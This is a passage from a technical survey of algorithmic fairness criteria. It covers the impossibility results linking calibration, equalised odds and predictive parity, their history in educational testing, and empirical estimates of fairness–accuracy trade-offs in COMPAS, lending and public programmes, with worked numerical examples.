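The left-hand side is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the rule flags people with Y = 0 as often as people with Y = 1, so it does no better than selecting people at random. Under the equalised-odds rule, TPR − FPR is 1/3, so the gap in selection rates is a third of the 20-point gap in base rates, or 6.7 points (40% versus 33.3%).

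McNamara, who proved this formula, concludes that a decision-maker who adopts equalised odds has accepted some redistribution of flags between groups, even if they reject statistical parity. For any rule that is better than chance but imperfect, TPR − FPR lies between 0 and 1, so equalised odds always makes the selection rates closer together than the base rates. McNamara adds that a selection gap *larger* than the gap in base rates appears to have no advantage in accuracy, but this is wrong for decisions made with a cutoff. The single cutoff in the worked example turns a 20-point gap in base rates into a 40-point gap in selection rates, and no rule is more accurate.

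The conflict weakens if error rates need only be approximately equal across groups. If each group's TPR and FPR may differ from the overall rates by a proportion δ, McNamara's bounds no longer rule out statistical parity in this example once δ reaches about 9%.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive the same condition and draw it on the plot of FPR and TPR used for ROC curves. If a rule flags a share q of a group, the group's two rates must lie on the line

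TPR = q / b − FPR × (1 − b) / b.

Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes. If q is the same for both groups, the lines cross only at (q, q), on the diagonal that represents flagging people at random. In the worked example, when a decision-maker flags half of each group, the lines cross only where the FPR and TPR are both 50%.

The result was already known, and the paper's main contribution is what it implies for audits. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, point to Dutch audits that compare a group's share of the people selected for checks with its share of the population. One such audit examined how officials chose students for checks on their grants. They prove that this comparison is the same as testing for statistical parity, which needs no data on outcomes. In their example, a bank shortlists mortgage applicants,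 of whom 33% in one group and 10% in the other would repay on time. The bank passes the audit if it shortlists 30% of each group. It can do this while shortlisting 70% of the good payers in each group, but 10% of the bad payers in the first and 26% in the second. A rule with equal error rates would fail the same audit. Where base rates might differ, such an audit cannot show whether error rates are equal.

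### Asking for less than calibration

Calibration requires scores to be numerically correct, which is arguably a demand for accuracy and not for fairness. A weaker requirement might avoid the conflict. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, test this with *base rate tracking*, which requires only that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. Adding 0.1 to every score in the worked example would destroy calibration but not base rate tracking, since the averages would be 0.7 and 0.5, still 0.2 apart.

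They show that the conflict remains. (By "equalised odds" they mean the two balance conditions on average scores, a usage that has caused some confusion.) For any score, the average minus the base rate equals

m_0 − b × (m_0 + 1 − m_1).

Base rate tracking makes this quantity the same in both groups, and the balance conditions make m_0 and m_1 each the same in both groups. So b × (m_0 + 1 − m_1) is also the same in both groups, and either the base rates are equal or the bracket is zero, which again means m_0 = 0 and m_1 = 1. Stewart and colleagues prove the same result for a version that uses the ratio of the average to the base rate instead of the difference. McNamara had already proved the difference version for two groups in 2019, under the name "non-equalised outcomes".

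Sufficiency, the other way to weaken calibration, allows all the equalities to hold. Suppose we relabel the scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the worked example as 1/3, 1, 0 and 2/3. People with the same label still have the same outcome rate in both groups, and in both groups the average label is 0.5 for people with Y = 0 and for people with Y = 1. But the labels put people in the wrong order, so nobody could use them as a measure of risk.

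### Which group has which errors

None of these theorems determines which group will have the higher FPR. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, answers this under two assumptions. A higher score must go with a higher outcome rate, which must be the same in both groups at each score. And one group must make up a steadily larger share of the people at each score as the score rises, the condition that Gaebler and Goel used for their test of discrimination. At any cutoff that flags some people in each group but not all of them, the group with the higher base rate then has

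- a higher selection rate,
- a higher FPR and a lower FNR,
- a PPV and an FOR at least as high as the other group's.

At any given score, the same share of each group has Y = 0. So if group A makes up a growing share of everyone as scores rise, it also makes up a growing share of the people with Y = 0, and any common cutoff flags a larger share of the people with Y = 0 in group A than in group B. The same argument for people with Y = 1 shows that group A has the lower FNR.

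Camp checked that COMPAS scores meet the second assumption for black and white defendants and approximately meet the first. In Broward County, black defendants had a higher FPR, PPV and FOR and a lower FNR, as the theorem predicts. He also proves a minimum size for the gaps. Either the ratio of the FNRs is at least the ratio of the base rates, or the ratio of the FPRs is at least the ratio of the shares with Y = 0. For COMPAS these minimums are 1.31 and 1.25, and the actual ratios were 1.70 and 1.91.

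Under these assumptions, a calibrated score with one cutoff cannot equalise even the FPR alone, whereas the 2016 theorems rule out only combinations of equalities. This result requires the second assumption. If 50 people in group C moved from a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, that group would have a slightly higher base rate than group B, but at a cutoff of 0.5 its FPR would still be less than half of group B's.

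Camp concludes that error rates have little or no ability to measure unfairness where risk distributions differ. The theorem supports a narrower claim, that a gap in error rates is expected from a calibrated score in these cases, and so is not evidence that the score is defective. It does not settle whether people in the group with the higher error rate have grounds for complaint.

### The same conflict in educational testing

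Researchers on educational and employment tests had encountered most of these issues by 1976. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces their debate. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as occurring when people with equal chances of succeeding at a job have unequal chances of being hired, which is close to the argument for a single threshold. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased if using the same formula for everyone to predict later performance from test scores gave predictions that were consistently too high or too low for some group. Her definition was a precursor of calibration by group. She compared black and white students' scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, with their grades at three colleges and found little bias. Later, larger studies found that the test predicted higher grades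 for black students than they earned.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's standard and still select too few people from the lower-scoring group. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. Miconi's 2017 theorem uses the same ratio. Thorndike wrote that the two definitions "will always be in conflict".

Richard Darlington proved a version of this in the same year. He expressed each criterion as a condition on correlations. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Let r_AY be the correlation between group and later performance, and r_SY the correlation between test score and later performance. Each criterion then fixes how strongly the score may correlate with the group. The last column assumes that r_AY is 0.2 and r_SY is 0.5.

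| Criterion | Correlation allowed between score and group | Example | Nearest modern criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | r_AY / r_SY | 0.4 | sufficiency |
| Thorndike's | r_AY | 0.2 | none in common use |
| Darlington's third | r_AY × r_SY | 0.1 | equalised odds |
| Darlington's fourth | 0 | 0 | statistical parity |

The first three agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly (r_SY is 1) or the groups do not differ in performance (r_AY is 0). Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. The table also shows that the worse a test predicts, the more Cleary's criterion allows its scores to differ between groups, and the less Darlington's third criterion does. Thorndike's lies between them, but Darlington warned that such a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

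His proof covers less than the modern ones. A correlation describes only the straight-line part of a relationship. As Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, his conditions match sufficiency and equalised odds only if group, score and performance jointly follow a normal distribution, and a variable with only two values, such as membership of group A or B, cannot be normally distributed. The 2016 theorems do not need this assumption, and they apply to calibrated probabilities and to the errors that result from applying a cutoff.

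The definitions for decisions also date from the 1970s. Nancy Cole proposed equal TPR in 1973, and Robert Linn described equal PPV in the same year without recommending it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick wrote down both equalised odds and full predictive parity, the criteria on the two sides of the COMPAS dispute. They rejected each separately, partly because they believed that equal error rates require equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify this as a mistake, and the worked example is a counterexample, since its groups have base rates of 60% and 40% and can still have equal error rates. Petersen and Novick did correctly prove that if Thorndike's ratio must match across groups both for selected people and for rejected ones, and base rates differ, then each group's selection rate must equal its base rate.

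The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject in March 1976, and then work on such definitions almost stopped. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace them with an explicit weighing of harms and benefits, and Linn argued that each definition contained value judgements that its users should state openly. In 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing" because the work had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

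## Combinations the theorems do not rule out

Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility theorem places all its conditions on a score, and Chouldechova's places all its conditions on a decision. Neither theorem covers the case where the *scores* are calibrated and the *decisions* based on them have equal error rates. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) prove that this combination is often possible, even with a single cutoff for everybody.

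### Equal error rates from calibrated scores

In the worked example, the equalised-odds rule with the fewest flags selects 400 people in group A and 333 in group B. Replace each person's score with the outcome rate among people in their group who received the same decision:

| | Flagged: people | New score | Not flagged: people | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 0.80 | 600 | 0.467 |
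| Group B | 333 | 0.64 | 667 | 0.28 |

The new scores are calibrated by group, because each score equals the outcome rate among the people who receive it. Applying a cutoff of 0.5 to everyone now reproduces the equalised-odds rule, with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 46.7% in both groups.

The theorems still hold. The decisions have equal error rates, but the PPVs are 80% and 64%, so they lack predictive parity. The new scores are calibrated, but their average among people with Y = 1 is 0.64 in group A and 0.47 in group B, so they are not balanced.

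A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives a smaller example, in which 40 of the 50 people in one group have the outcome and 10 of the 50 in the other. In each group, a classifier flags everyone with the outcome and a fifth of those without it. The post describes such cases as unlikely in practice, because the two groups' ROC curves would have to meet at exactly the chosen error rates. A lottery removes this obstacle, as it did for group B here.

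Reich and Vijaykumar show that a rule can come from a cutoff on calibrated scores if and only if, in every group, the rule's PPV is at least the cutoff and its FOR is below the cutoff. The condition is necessary because the PPV is an average of scores at or above the cutoff and the FOR is an average of scores below it. It is sufficient because each group's PPV and FOR can then serve as that group's two scores.

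This limits which cutoffs are possible. If both groups in the worked example have the same error rates, TPR / FPR can't exceed 2.67, the ratio in group A when only people with a score of 0.8 are flagged. Group B starts from odds of 0.67, so its PPV can't exceed 64%. With a cutoff above 0.64, the only solution is to flag nobody. By the same reasoning, the FOR in group A can't be below 36%, so a cutoff of 0.36 or less means flagging everybody. If a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive, the cutoff is one third, which would require flagging all 2,000 people. More informative data widen the range of workable cutoffs.

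The two-value scores lose information, and accuracy falls from 70% to 66.7%, as it did under the equalised-odds rule itself. They lose more than necessary, since group B could keep its original scores of 0.2 and 0.4 for everyone the rule doesn't flag. Reich and Vijaykumar therefore give an algorithm that chooses the best common error rates and then finds the most accurate calibrated scores that produce them, partly by reassigning people to new scores at random. But no algorithm can leave group A's scores unchanged, because the 300 people there with a true probability of 0.6 must get a score below 0.5, and calibration allows that only if they are pooled with people at lower risk.

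Using a single cutoff on a calibrated score is therefore a much weaker requirement than single-threshold fairness. The rule flags people whose true probability is 0.6 in group B but not in group A. This difference is hidden in the scores, as it was in redlining, though for a purpose that more people would defend. The rule also works only if the decision-maker relies on the score. A judge who read the files could identify the people in group A whose true probability is 0.6 and detain them anyway.

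Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS with a cutoff of 0.54, the reoffending probability at the lowest score that ProPublica counted as higher risk. The method removed the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. This shows that calibrated scores did not make those gaps inevitable, but PPV still has to differ between the groups.

Their second test concerned a hypothetical lender who accepts only applicants with a repayment probability above about 0.9. Using a national survey with over 1,800 features, they predicted whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. They required equal TPR, but not equal FPR, for people with and without education beyond secondary school.

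| Method | TPR: more educated, less educated | FPR: more educated, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all features | 79.5%, 66.1% | 34.1%, 25.5% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated scores with equal TPR | 72.7%, 72.7% | 29.9%, 33.9% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate, sensitive features removed | 60.3%, 51.8% | 20.2%, 23.0% | 0.591 |

Equalising TPR without calibrated scores led to the same loss of 0.532, so calibration did not increase the loss. The lender and creditworthy applicants in both groups also did better under this method than under the common practice of removing sensitive features. Most of that advantage comes from keeping the data, since the lender did best with every feature and no fairness requirement.

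### Calibration with one balance condition

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) ask how far error rates computed directly from the scores can be equal across groups. They define the *generalised FPR* as the average score of people with Y = 0, and the *generalised FNR* as one minus the average score of people with Y = 1. Making both equal across groups is the same as meeting Kleinberg and colleagues' two balance conditions, which calibration rules out. Pleiss and colleagues therefore try to equalise only one of the two rates, or a weighted sum of them.

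By the equation in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof, a calibrated score's generalised FPR is always the group's odds, b / (1 − b), times its generalised FNR. The two rates therefore rise and fall together, and making the score less informative raises both. If nobody can improve the score for the group with the higher rate, the only way to equalise that rate is to make the other group's score worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by giving a random share α of the other group their base rate as a score and leaving the rest unchanged. The score stays calibrated because a random sample of a group has the group's base rate. The share needed is

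α = (target rate − current rate) / (rate if everyone had the base rate − current rate).

Suppose two groups have the base rates of groups A and B but much better data, so that everyone's true probability is 0.1 or 0.9. Then 625 people in group A and 375 in group B are at 0.9, and the generalised FPR is 22.5% in A and 15% in B. If everyone in group B had a score of 0.4, its generalised FPR would be 40%. Raising B's rate to match A's therefore requires an α of 7.5 / 25, or 30%, so 300 random members of group B get a score of 0.4.

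This equalises the generalised FPR, but the generalised FNR in group B rises from 22.5% to 33.75%, while group A's stays at 15%. With a cutoff of 0.5, about 112 people in group B whose true probability is 0.9 are no longer flagged, and the group's expected mistakes rise from 100 to 190. The ordinary FPR, which counts flags instead of averaging scores, was already lower in group B (6.3%) than in group A (15.6%). The method lowers group B's to 4.4%, which widens the gap that ProPublica complained about.

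In the original worked example, the method cannot equalise either generalised error rate. The generalised FPR is 50% in group A and 33.3% in group B. Giving everyone in group B that group's base rate as their score would raise its generalised FPR only to 40%, the maximum for a calibrated score. Equalising the generalised FNR is impossible for the same reason.

Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with COMPAS, where equalising the generalised FPR by race was infeasible. McNamara's regression helps to show why, since Black defendants who did not reoffend had an average prediction of 47.8%, but giving every other defendant their group's average prediction would produce only about 41%. Reich and Vijaykumar could still equalise the error rates of COMPAS decisions because those rates depend on which side of a cutoff people fall, not on their average score.

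The other two experiments were feasible. With income data, Pleiss and colleagues equalised the generalised FNR between men and women, but the gap in generalised FPR grew. With heart disease records for 906 adults, they compared middle-aged and older people and weighted a false negative three times as heavily as a false positive. The weighted sums of the two error rates were already nearly equal, so almost nothing had to change. The two groups would still suffer different kinds of error, because only the weighted sums were equal.

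Pleiss and colleagues call their findings "unsettling" because the method gives one group worse predictions without improving the other's. It also withholds information about people picked at random, which is hard to justify to a patient or defendant. A better algorithm could spread the burden more evenly within the group, but it couldn't reduce the total. This is because, for a given base rate, a calibrated score's generalised FPR determines its generalised FNR, so every calibrated score that meets the target has the same two rates. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to compromise between them.

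### Full predictive parity of decisions

The combinations so far keep the scores calibrated. A decision-maker might instead want the decisions to carry the same information in each group, with equal PPV and equal FOR. Calibrated scores don't guarantee this, as the single cutoff in the worked example showed. Benger and Ligett point out that if a score satisfies statistical parity or separation, so does every decision made with a common cutoff on it, but applying a cutoff can break sufficiency.

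Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, show that when both groups have the same possible scores, a single cutoff that flags only people with the highest score always gives equal PPV, but other single cutoffs may not. In the worked example, flagging only people at 0.8 gives a PPV of 80% in both groups, but the FOR is 46.7% in group A and 35.6% in group B. When the groups have the same possible scores, a separate cutoff for each group can equalise either PPV or FOR, but not always both.

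Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, find the most profitable rule under each requirement. If the only requirement is equal PPV and the common PPV must be t, the bank's average profit per loan is fixed. If that profit is positive, the bank earns the most by making as many loans as possible. In a group with a base rate below t, it lends to the safest applicants first and stops when their average repayment probability falls to t. In a group with a base rate above t, lending to everyone would make the PPV too high, so the bank refuses the safest applicants, which lowers the PPV to t with the fewest refusals.

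In one of their simulations, a bank earns 7 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, so its ordinary cutoff is a repayment probability of 0.3. The larger group has 20,000 people and a base rate of 39%, and the smaller group has 2,000 people and a base rate of 60%. Under equal PPV, the bank lends to everyone above 0.37 in the larger group, but in the smaller group it lends to everyone *below* 0.84 and nobody above it. When the groups are the same size, the bank lends to people above a cutoff in both groups, but the cutoff is 0.44 for the disadvantaged group, which has the lower base rate, and only 0.08 for the other.

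Baumann and colleagues also trained a model on ProPublica's data and calculated the best cutoffs for detaining white and non-white defendants:

| Which mistake is worse | One cutoff | Equal PPV: white, non-white | Equal FOR: white, non-white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.57, 0.47 |
| False positive, by a lot | 0.85 | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.62 |
| False negative, by a lot | 0.15 | 0.27, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.15 |

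In five of the six comparisons, non-white defendants get the lower cutoff, so a court would detain them on weaker evidence. The table also shows that PPV was already nearly equal at a cutoff of 0.85, as was FOR at 0.15. A tool's results on either measure can therefore change when a court moves the cutoff, even if its scores stay the same.

### Which pairs of PPV and FOR are possible

Benger and Ligett solve the full problem, equal PPV and equal FOR together, for scores with any finite number of values. For a group with base rate b and selection rate q,

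b = q × PPV + (1 − q) × FOR.

For a useful rule, the PPV is therefore above the base rate and the FOR below it. At a given selection rate, the best rule for a fixed number of places also gives the highest possible PPV and the lowest possible FOR. Replacing some of its choices with random ones moves both rates towards the base rate. Each group's reachable pairs thus fill a region between the point (b, b) and a boundary made by the cutoffs. In the worked example, the boundaries pass through these points:

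| People flagged | Group A: PPV, FOR | Group B: PPV, FOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 80%, 46.7% | 80%, 35.6% |
| 0.6 and above | 71.4%, 33.3% | 66.7%, 28.6% |
| 0.4 and above | 64.4%, 20% | 53.3%, 20% |

Full predictive parity is possible where the groups' regions overlap. Benger and Ligett prove that the best solution lies on the edge of the overlap, and find it as follows:

1. Calculate each group's boundary from its scores and the number of people at each one.
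2. Start with a common PPV equal to the higher base rate, and increase it. At each value, find the lowest FOR that both groups can reach.
3. Calculate the cost along this edge. Each stretch requires solving only quadratic equations.
4. At the cheapest point, use a cutoff in any group whose own boundary passes through the point, with a lottery at one score if necessary. In a group that could do better than this point, mix a cutoff with random selection.

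In the worked example, the decision-maker can keep group B's cutoff at 0.5 and flag 125 more people in group A, chosen by lottery from the 200 with a score of 0.4. Group A then has 825 flagged people, of whom 550 have the outcome, and 175 unflagged people, of whom 50 do. Its PPV is therefore 66.7% and its FOR is 28.6%, the same as in group B.

| | Single cutoff | Equalised odds, fewest flags | Full predictive parity |
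|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in A, in B | 700, 300 | 400, 333 | 825, 300 |
| PPV in A, in B | 71.4%, 66.7% | 80%, 64% | 66.7%, 66.7% |
| FOR in A, in B | 33.3%, 28.6% | 46.7%, 28% | 28.6%, 28.6% |
| FPR in A, in B | 50%, 16.7% | 20%, 20% | 68.75%, 16.7% |
| FNR in A, in B | 16.7%, 50% | 46.7%, 46.7% | 8.3%, 50% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 66.7% | 68.75% |

Full predictive parity reduces accuracy less than equalised odds does here, but it moves the cutoffs in the opposite direction. Under a single cutoff, group A has the higher PPV and the higher FOR, so parity can be reached by flagging more of its members, which lowers both. Equalised odds requires flagging fewer of them. An equally accurate way to reach parity keeps group A's cutoff and removes the flags of 125 people in group B with a score of 0.6. Both solutions widen the difference in selection rates. If a flag means a loan, the first gives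 more loans to group A, which already had more, and the second takes loans away from group B.

The same thing happened in Benger and Ligett's experiments. In the credit data, a flag means a loan, and in the COMPAS data it means a prediction of reoffending.

| Data and groups | PPV, one cutoff | FOR, one cutoff | Common PPV, FOR | Accuracy before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit scores: white, black | 91%, 79% | 20%, 13% | 91%, 23% | 88.2%, 86.8% |
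| COMPAS: white, black | 66%, 68% | 33%, 36% | 64%, 33% | 66.3%, 65.6% |
| California incomes: men, women | 80%, 76% | 17%, 14% | about 78%, 15% | 81.9%, 81.7% |

Raising the PPV for black borrowers from 79% to 91% requires a stricter cutoff, so fewer of them get loans. The rule for black defendants flags everyone with a COMPAS score of 5 or more. This cutoff is lower than the most accurate one and, by the equation above, raises the share of black defendants flagged by about ten percentage points. The losses in accuracy are small, but in both cases reaching parity partly burdens the group that critics of these tools want to protect.

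The scores in the income data were only approximately calibrated, so PPV still differed by about half a percentage point on average on new data, and FOR by slightly less. Benger and Ligett prove that the gap produced by calibration errors is at most twice the largest error in any score.

Another drawback is inconsistent treatment of individuals. Baumann and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, the best rule with full predictive parity flags some people while leaving higher-risk people in the same group unflagged, and does so in all but one group. The worked example is a special case because the two groups' boundaries meet at the best point. The boundaries do not meet there in the FICO and COMPAS data, where no cutoff on white people's scores could match the pair that was best overall. The rule therefore had to make decisions about white people less informative. One way to do this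 for COMPAS is to release some high-scoring white defendants at random and detain some low-scoring ones.

Parity in positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR) is harder to achieve with more groups. The common PPV must be above every group's base rate, the common FOR must be below every group's base rate, and the groups' regions of achievable PPV and FOR pairs must all overlap. When they don't, Benger and Ligett suggest minimising the differences between groups instead.

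### Declining to decide

Canetti and colleagues add a third option, *deferring* a case to someone else, such as a parole board or doctor. Their simpler method uses two cutoffs per group. It flags people above the upper cutoff, leaves people below the lower one unflagged, and defers those in between. This can equalise PPV and FOR among the people it decides about. In the worked example, deferring 125 people at 0.4 in group A and 125 at 0.6 in group B gives both groups a PPV of 71.4% and an FOR of 28.6%. The FPRs among decided cases still differ widely, at 61.5% and 9.1%.

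The second method equalises all four rates by deferring people until the remaining members of each group have the same distribution of scores. Any common cutoff then produces identical rates. In the worked example, it can keep the smaller of the two groups' numbers at each score:

| Score | Decided in each group | Deferred in A | Deferred in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
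| 0.6 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, both groups have a PPV of 66.7% and an FPR, FNR and FOR of 33.3%. This is consistent with the theorems because the base rate among decided cases is 50% in both groups. Deferral has confined the difference in base rates to the undecided cases, where 75% of the people from group A and 25% of those from group B have the outcome.

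The equality therefore depends on how the deferred cases are decided. Applying a cutoff of 0.5 to them would flag all those from group A and none of those from group B, which would exactly restore the original single-threshold decisions. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees nothing about the whole process, and that the theorems apply again once every case has been decided. They suggest that the process might still be fair in another sense if the later decision-maker never made mistakes. A reviewer with better information would improve matters, but the gain would come from the information.

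The second method also defers mostly the people who are easiest to classify, since 600 of the 800 have a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. An organisation would normally want its limited number of expert reviewers to see the hardest cases, which are the people at 0.4 and 0.6.

Equal deferral rates don't ensure equal burdens, because the effect of deferral depends on what happens while people wait. If a flag means detention and deferred defendants stay in jail until a hearing, the 400 deferred people in group A would have been in jail anyway, but the 400 in group B would have gone home. Three quarters of those in group B have only a 20% chance of reoffending. If a flag means a loan, the delay harms group A's best applicants, while weak applicants in group B get a second chance.

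Canetti and colleagues tried three versions on the COMPAS data: deferring only white defendants, deferring only black defendants, and deferring equal shares of both. All three can equalise the four rates among decided cases. In the worked example, deferring people from only one group would mean deferring 750 of its 1,000 members. This is fewer people in total than the 800 above, but most of that group would get no decision, while everyone in the other group would get one.

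## How large the conflict is in real data

The theorems prove that the criteria conflict, but they don't show how much a real court or bank would lose by adopting one of the criteria. Estimates of this loss vary widely. One study found that equal detention rates would lead released defendants to commit 9% more violent crime, while another found that equalising true positive rates in four public programmes caused almost no loss.

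### Broward County

The 9% estimate comes from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who used ProPublica's records on 3,377 black and white defendants. The outcome Y was an arrest for a violent crime within two years. COMPAS scores have only ten levels and were not fitted to Broward County, so the researchers trained their own logistic regression on everything in the records except race. Adding race did not improve the model's ranking of defendants.

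They compared four rules for detaining 30% of defendants, about the share with a COMPAS score of 5 or more. One rule used a single cutoff. The others satisfied statistical parity, equal FPR, or conditional statistical parity, which here meant equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions (none, 1–2, 3–4, or 5 and more). For each criterion, they found the cutoffs that prevented as much violent crime as possible. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model and cutoffs on 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the other 30%.

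| Criterion | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal FPR | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" means that the single cutoff would have released the person. Since every rule detains the same number of people, for each low-risk person detained, a riskier one is released. But the single cutoff detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no violent rearrest, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

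The effects are slightly larger in the worked example. When 1,000 of the 2,000 people are detained, statistical parity raises the number of reoffenders released by 13%, from 300 to 340, and 20% of detainees are low risk. Equal FPR raises it by 11%, to 333, and 17% of detainees are low risk.

The increases in crime are relative. Suppose a court uses a single cutoff to release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 10% of those released, or 70 people, commit a violent crime. Statistical parity would raise that number to about 76, and the court would detain 51 low-risk defendants in place of 51 riskier ones.

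These estimates depend on the model's probabilities being good enough to identify who is low risk, and on detention preventing the crimes defendants would otherwise have committed. They also depend on arrests being a fair measure of crime, which is more plausible for violent crime than for drug offences. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept defendants with two years of follow-up, but kept those with less only if they had already reoffended. The same rule inflated reoffending rates in ProPublica's main file, so the level of violent crime is probably too high here as well.

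The sample is also small. If 10% of released defendants reoffend, a 9% increase is about six more crimes in each test set of roughly 1,000 people. Averaging over 100 splits keeps the result from depending on any one split, but all the splits come from the same 3,377 defendants.

The results also depend on policy choices. A court that adopted statistical parity could keep crime down by detaining more than 30% of defendants. The effect of conditional statistical parity depends on which facts count as legitimate grounds for treating defendants differently. If every recorded fact counted, the criterion would not restrict the court.

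### Public programmes with few places

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied four cases in which a programme could help only a limited number of people. Three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

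| Setting | What Y = 1 means | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | jailed within a year | 12% | 500 | white and non-white residents |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | violation found within a year | 43% | 500 | richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School dropout, El Salvador | student does not return next year | 25% | 10,000 | students old for their grade and others |
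| DonorsChoose | project not fully funded in four months | 24% | 1,000 | poorer schools and others |

In most of these cases, people who are flagged get help, so the researchers used equal opportunity as their criterion and measured the ratio of the groups' TPRs. They measured accuracy by the PPV among those selected. They chose a cutoff for each group using one period's data and tested it on the next period, repeating this over 5 to 10 periods in each setting.

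Without group-specific cutoffs, the true positive rate (TPR) was 50% higher for white residents in the Kansas programme, and the gap was as much as 250% in El Salvador. Group-specific cutoffs substantially reduced these differences, and the average positive predictive value (PPV) changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

Rodolfa and colleagues also found that none of the changes in PPV was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84. With so few periods, these tests could easily miss a real loss, so the size of the changes is better evidence than the p-values. Even a drop of one percentage point in PPV would mean that the 10,000 students selected in El Salvador included 100 fewer future dropouts, but in Kansas it would mean only five fewer people correctly selected.

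They suggest that the loss was small partly because the programmes had so few places. The worked example shows how this can happen. With 200 places, the best rule selects only from the 500 people with a score of 0.8. A fair lottery among them would give about 160 places to group A and 40 to group B, for TPRs of 21.3% and 8%. Giving group A 120 places and group B 80 makes both TPRs 16%, and the PPV is still 80%. With 1,000 places, equal TPR lowers the PPV from 70% to 66.7%, because the rule has to replace people at 0.6 with people at 0.4.

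Their own data neither confirm nor refute this explanation. In Kansas, the adjustment barely changed PPV for any number of places they tried, so the loss in PPV did not grow noticeably over that range. They also expect a larger loss where the data predict outcomes much less well for one group, since that group's cutoff would have to move further.

### Meeting several criteria approximately

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines how often FPR, FNR and PPV can all be roughly equal at once. Chouldechova's identity rules out exact equality when base rates differ, apart from the exceptions described earlier, but many decision-makers would accept a gap of a few percentage points.

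They first counted the combinations of rates that the identity allows, in steps of one percentage point, across all pairs of base rates. The count rises from 3,640 with exact equality to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remain even when base rates differ by nearly 20 points. However, the count includes combinations that no available data could produce.

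For FPR, FNR and accuracy, they derive a formula. If each rate may differ between groups by at most γ and the base rates differ by g, the share of all possible pairs of FPR and FNR that can meet the tolerance is

4γ / g − 4γ² / g².

For a gap of 20 points and a tolerance of 5 points, the allowed pairs make up 75% of all possible pairs of FPR and FNR. In these pairs, the two rates are within 2γ / g of each other, here 50 points. This large share is not very surprising, because all three rates can be exactly equal across groups whenever FPR equals FNR, as under the equalised-odds rule in the worked example, where both are one third. Half of the allowed pairs also describe rules that are worse than chance.

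The second test used real data on exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes, with 32 combinations of outcome and group. For lists of different sizes, a computer searched for a set of people to flag that kept each group's FPR, FNR and PPV between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. About 70% of the people on the list had to have the outcome, and the search could not lower that share to meet the criteria. It succeeded at every list size for 15 combinations, at some sizes for 14 and at none for 3. Sets were easier to find when base rates were similar or close to 50%. Splitting people by both race and sex, instead of race alone, increased the largest difference in base rates for all five outcomes tested. But the range of workable list sizes shrank only for income, where the longest workable list fell from 50% to 35% of the people. The range stayed the same for two outcomes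 and grew for the other two.

The search used everyone's actual outcome. Bell and colleagues argue that if a suitable set exists, then so does a model that selects it, but that model might only be a list of the people in the set. A real decision-maker doesn't know the outcomes in advance and so can't choose which mistakes to make. The experiment therefore shows that the criteria can be met together within this tolerance, but not that anyone could train a model to meet them.

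Their test is also easy to pass when the list is short. In the diabetes data, 90% of women and 45% of men had diabetes, yet the search succeeded for lists of 5% to 10% of patients. Such a list misses most patients with diabetes in both groups, so the ratio of the FNRs is close to 1 even when the TPRs are far apart. By Chouldechova's identity, equal PPV and equal FPR would require flagging men with diabetes about 11 times as often as women with diabetes, and several times as often even with the tolerance. Rodolfa and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing TPRs.

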